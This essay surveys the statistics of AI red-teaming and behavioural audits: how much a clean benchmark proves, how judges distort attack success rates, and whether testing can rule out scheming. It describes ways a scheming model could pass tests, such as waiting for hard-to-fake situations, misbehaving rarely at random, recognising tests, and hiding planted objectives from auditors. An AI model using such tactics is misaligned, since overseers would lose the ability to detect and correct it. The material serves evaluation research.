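A search for failures ends either with an input that makes the target model fail or with the budget spent and nothing found. If a failure recurs when the tester runs the input again, the model can fail in that way, however well it behaves elsewhere. A clean result shows only that this search did not succeed. The inputs a tester tries are a small part of all possible inputs, so

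highest *p*(*x*) among the inputs tried ≤ highest *p*(*x*) among all inputs

A search can therefore show that the worst case is at least this bad, but not that it is no worse.

A reported failure can be a scoring error. The post *scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes a project that tested whether models misbehave secretly when they think nobody is watching. OpenAI's o1 gave by far the strongest signal, but the team then read the transcripts and found that the scoring program had counted an empty file, which was part of the set-up, as a secret violation before the model had done anything. Of 712 affected runs, 676 were false alarms, and the signal disappeared.

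The same project nearly produced the opposite error. A detector recorded Claude Opus 4.6 acting against a harmful plan in only 12% of runs, because it counted only secret actions. The model had responded in all 60 runs, mostly by objecting openly in its report. According to the post, reading ten transcripts at the start would have caught both errors.

### The weight of a clean benchmark

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should reassure anyone. The simplest case is a fixed set of *n* independent prompts and two hypotheses about the harm rate, which is the share of prompts that draw a harmful response. Under the riskier hypothesis the rate is *p*, and under the safer one it is half that. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a clean result is under each:

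Λ = [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

Multiplying the earlier odds of the riskier hypothesis by Λ gives the new odds. If Λ is 1, the result is equally likely either way and changes nothing. To bring Λ down to a chosen value τ, the tester needs

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)] ≈ −2 ln τ / *p*

At a harm rate of 1%, 138 clean prompts double the odds of the safer hypothesis, and 458 raise them tenfold. At a rate of 0.1%, 520 clean prompts give a likelihood ratio (Λ) of 0.77, so someone who started at even odds would still assign the riskier hypothesis a 44% probability.

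| Harm rate under the riskier hypothesis | Clean prompts to double the odds | To raise them tenfold | To raise them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column to use depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, Kaur's rule requires the hundredfold change. Even then, "safer" means only that the model has half the harm rate, so in the first row the safer model still fails on one prompt in 200.

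Kaur also finds that at a 1% harm rate, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence about the rate as a single observed failure. Both results favour the safer hypothesis, by about 14 to 1 for no failures and 7 to 1 for one, because the riskier hypothesis predicts about five failures and the safer one between two and three. A clean result provides almost no evidence about whether the model can produce the harmful output at all. A reproduced failure raises the odds that the model has this capability by a factor of up to 20, if the test procedure would produce a false finding only 5% of the time.

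### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. A model with a 1% harm rate would get a clean result on 299 prompts less than 5% of the time, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. For a harm rate of 0.1%, getting below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the suites has. A model with that rate would get a clean result on AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, 59% of the time.

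Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more prompts. A tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the eight suites, the chance of detecting that drop ranges from 14.9% to 59.3%.

Kaur's audit examines sample sizes more than the suites themselves, because it assumes the harm rates and takes only the number of prompts from each suite. One of the eight suites, XSTest, mainly measures excessive refusal, and another consists of multiple-choice questions. The calculations also treat prompts as independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of similar prompts, which weaken the evidence as overlapping seeds do in Petri.

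A clean result also applies only to the kind of prompt tested. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Because those queries came from ordinary use, the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble prompts from real attackers.

### When the search adapts

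Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, report that optimised prompts raised one small model's average danger score from 0.09 to 0.79. A low danger score on fixed prompts may therefore be a poor guide to what a determined attacker would find. An adaptive search can also fail to find dangerous responses, but calculating what that result proves requires a different method than for fixed prompts, because each prompt depends on earlier results.

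Kaur replaces the harm rate with the success rate of the whole search. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the search finds a failure if the model is unsafe, and *q*₀ the chance that it finds one if the model is acceptable. An unsuccessful search is then worth

log₂[(1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁)] bits

Each bit doubles the odds of the safer hypothesis. If the rates are 90% and 10%, one unsuccessful search gives log₂(0.9/0.1), or 3.17 bits. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that at a harm rate of one in a thousand. If both rates are 90%, an unsuccessful search gives no evidence, because it is equally likely with either model. With rates of 90% and 85%, even five unsuccessful searches give only 2.92 bits. These rates are illustrative, and Kaur does not estimate them for any real method.

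A clean result can therefore be weak evidence even when the search has a high attack success rate. The tester also needs to know how often the search reports success against acceptable models. To estimate *q*₁, the tester can run the search on a positive control, a model known to have the problem. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their searches catch them.

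In adaptive red-teaming, a whole campaign counts as one trial. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, counting them as a hundred trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence. An independent repetition has to start from scratch, with a different operator or random seed.

Separate campaigns can still miss the same unsafe models. By Kaur's formula, five clean campaigns at 90% and 10% favour the safer hypothesis by 9⁵, or about 59,000 to 1. But if the 90% is an average because every campaign catches the same nine unsafe models in ten, no number of clean campaigns can favour the safer hypothesis by more than 10 to 1.

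Kaur does not settle how well adaptive search scales as harms become rarer. If adaptive search can find rare harms with far fewer independent trials than a benchmark needs, the limits in the table would not apply to it. But Kaur suspects that the difficulty may get worse, because a model that recognises tests could follow the same strategy in all of them, and further testing would then add little.

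### Comparing attack success rates

People often use attack success rates to argue that one model is safer than another or that one attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such comparisons only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

One published comparison fails the first condition. A research team reported that its new attack succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older attack. The team generated one response per request for the older attack but 392 for its own, keeping the one that a scoring model rated most harmful. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the new attack could have scored higher without being any better per attempt.

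As a simple baseline, Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each unaltered request 50 times at a high temperature. On another Llama 2 model, this succeeded for 83% of requests. The best of 17 more elaborate attacks in an earlier study reached 88%, as scored by a similar but not identical judge.

The second condition fails if the judge makes different errors on different models. Suppose that two models both fail half the time, and that the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. For one model it catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 30% of safe responses, so the measured rate is

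0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%

For the other model, it catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of safe responses, so it flags 46% of all responses. The models look 14 points apart although they are equally safe.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they ran eight real judges on the same responses from two Llama models. For one attack, a human annotator put the success rates at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, too close to tell apart. OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama 3 look worse, at 7.7% against 3.5% for Llama 2, mainly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look worse, at 4.4% against 1.9% for Llama 3, mainly because it missed fake news and fake reviews that Llama 3 wrote. The HarmBench gap could be chance, but researchers who used only one of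 these judges might well have drawn the wrong conclusion. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harm.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest discrepancy between judging methods. A group of translation-based attacks succeeded in 96.0% of cases when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but in 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. On one target, 31 of 50 responses only translated the request back into English.

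The ranking of two attacks also depended on their budgets. On the same target, the first led the second by 32 percentage points when the first could draw up to 25 responses and the second only one. When both could draw at most five, the first trailed by 50 points. Nguyen and colleagues had also cut the first attack's separate searches from five to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

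### Can a clean search rule out scheming?

A scheming model deliberately works against its developer's safety measures and hides this. Redwood Research's essay *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* argues against relying on tests to rule out scheming. Redwood Research is a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy.

Suppose a developer wants to block 95% of scheming models and accepts wrongly blocking 10% of honest ones. A clean result must then be 18 times (0.90/0.05) as likely from an honest model as from a scheming one. The essay rounds this to 20. Behavioural tests might provide a factor of 2, according to a guess in the essay, but probably not 10. Even Kaur's illustrative search, with rates of 90% and 10%, provides a factor of only 9.

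The guess is low partly because a scheming model can wait for a situation that is hard to fake. It might act only when it sees a million tokens of convincing work at an AI company, including research papers that did not exist when the developer ran the tests. More realistic audits, such as those in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, reduce this problem but do not eliminate it.

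A model that cannot tell tests from real use could still misbehave rarely and at random. The essay assumes that a developer can test about one input for every 1,000 the model will receive in use, so a model that misbehaves rarely enough can easily pass every test and still misbehave during deployment. This strategy works badly if there are only a few chances to do serious damage, because the model would probably miss them.

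Searching harder does not solve the problem, because current models are so easy to confuse that a strong enough search will make almost any of them behave badly, whether or not they are scheming. A found failure is then weak evidence of scheming. If the search finds failures in 90% of scheming models and 85% of non-scheming ones, a found failure favours the scheming hypothesis by only 1.06 to 1.

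In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue more generally that a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They accept behavioural tests as evidence that a capability is present, but not that a hidden objective is absent.

### Replies to the objection

The essay acknowledges that tests could give strong evidence that a model is scheming. Weak schemers may be careless, and a model that tries to escape may have to take a series of clearly incriminating actions. Redwood Research therefore recommends some behavioural red-teaming, but says a responsible developer in a hurry should put three times as much effort into other ways of controlling the model.

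The best way to test whether a clean audit can be trusted is to plant saboteurs among the models and see whether the audit finds them. In the blind test by Treutlein and colleagues, the human auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for all three saboteurs and below 50% for both harmless models. Some of the saboteurs acted blatantly in fewer than 1% of ordinary coding sessions, so the audit could find behaviour that was rare in normal use. But three saboteurs is a small sample, and a method that catches only 37% of such models would still catch all three about one time in twenty. The saboteurs also had not learned to hide, so the result mainly supports trusting a clean audit to rule out open sabotage.

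Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a harder test in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and to avoid admitting it. An auditor agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary conversation, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. Adding summaries of Petri transcripts lowered this to 30.9%. The best tool, which used a second model to generate varied prompts, raised it to 58.0%.

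These figures roughly indicate how much evidence a clean audit might provide. If the auditor never raised a false alarm, a clean audit using ordinary conversation would favour the harmless hypothesis by 1/(1 − 0.355), or about 1.6 to 1. With the best tool, the ratio would be 1/(1 − 0.58), or about 2.4 to 1. Both ratios are close to the essay's guess of 2 and far below 20.

The agreement is partly luck, though. Some of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, are not scheming, and the auditor was a fairly small model. Naming the exact behaviour is also harder than noticing that something is wrong. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it. Its advantage largely disappeared on models that learned from examples and then received the stronger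 training against confessing. A developer worried about a real schemer would not know which of these cases it more closely resembled.

Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to examine models' internal activity as well. They cite an experiment in which simple classifiers applied to that activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. In AuditBench, however, similar tools did worse than the best conversational ones. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* adds that internal evidence alone is unlikely to persuade other people to take costly action. It may still help a developer decide where to look for behaviour that would persuade them.

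Tom Davidson, in a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, is more optimistic that scheming will come to light if it exists. He argues that if weak schemers behave well to avoid detection, developers can have them design better tests for the next generation. The plan depends on the schemers doing that work honestly. Treutlein and colleagues were studying the danger that models sabotage safety research, so developers would need a way to check the work.

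Developers use clean audits as part of a larger argument. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, cited Anthropic's audits when they judged the risk from its deployed models "very low, but not fully negligible". A later critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that the card's evidence does not fully support some of its reassurance, partly because the model showed signs of recognising tests. It does not conclude that the model is unsafe.

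### What a report of an adaptive campaign must state

Published reports rarely give readers enough information to weigh a result. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), looked at six well-known exercises and found no common standard for disclosure. Only half had published examples of the harmful behaviour they found. In a preliminary review of nine model reports, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard format for reporting an evaluation's background and design choices. A report on an adaptive campaign needs at least the following.

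- The budget should include the number of independent campaigns, the attempts allowed per request and the responses drawn per attempt. The report also has to say which of these it is counting. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gave four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the testers had drawn five responses to each prompt. As Kaur points out, readers cannot work out the failure rate per response from that.

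- The stopping rule shows whether a clean result could have turned out otherwise. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on the AI Alignment Forum, suspects from the Claude 4 system card that Anthropic kept adjusting the model until enough tests passed. Such a rule guarantees that the released model passes most of the tests, whether or not it is safe.

- A description of the pool should say where the starting prompts came from, which harms they cover and whether answering them would be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten prompts that an earlier study had used as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activities. Answering would have clearly broken the rules in only one case.

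- For the judge, readers need the definition of harm, the model version, the instructions and the score that counts as a failure. In one comparison by Wan and colleagues, raising that score from 3 to 5 on a five-point scale cut the measured success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. The report should also give the judge's error rates separately for each target and attack method, and say whether the conclusions hold under a second judge.

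- Failed attempts show how much effort a failure took to find. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures the time to the first failure within a fixed budget, which separates a model that gives way on the second attempt from one that gives way on the fortieth. The report should list every campaign, including those before a restart or a repair, and count crashed runs separately from refusals. Suppose that a search misses an unsafe model half the time. If a team runs it five times and publishes only a clean run, it has a 97% chance of having one to publish.
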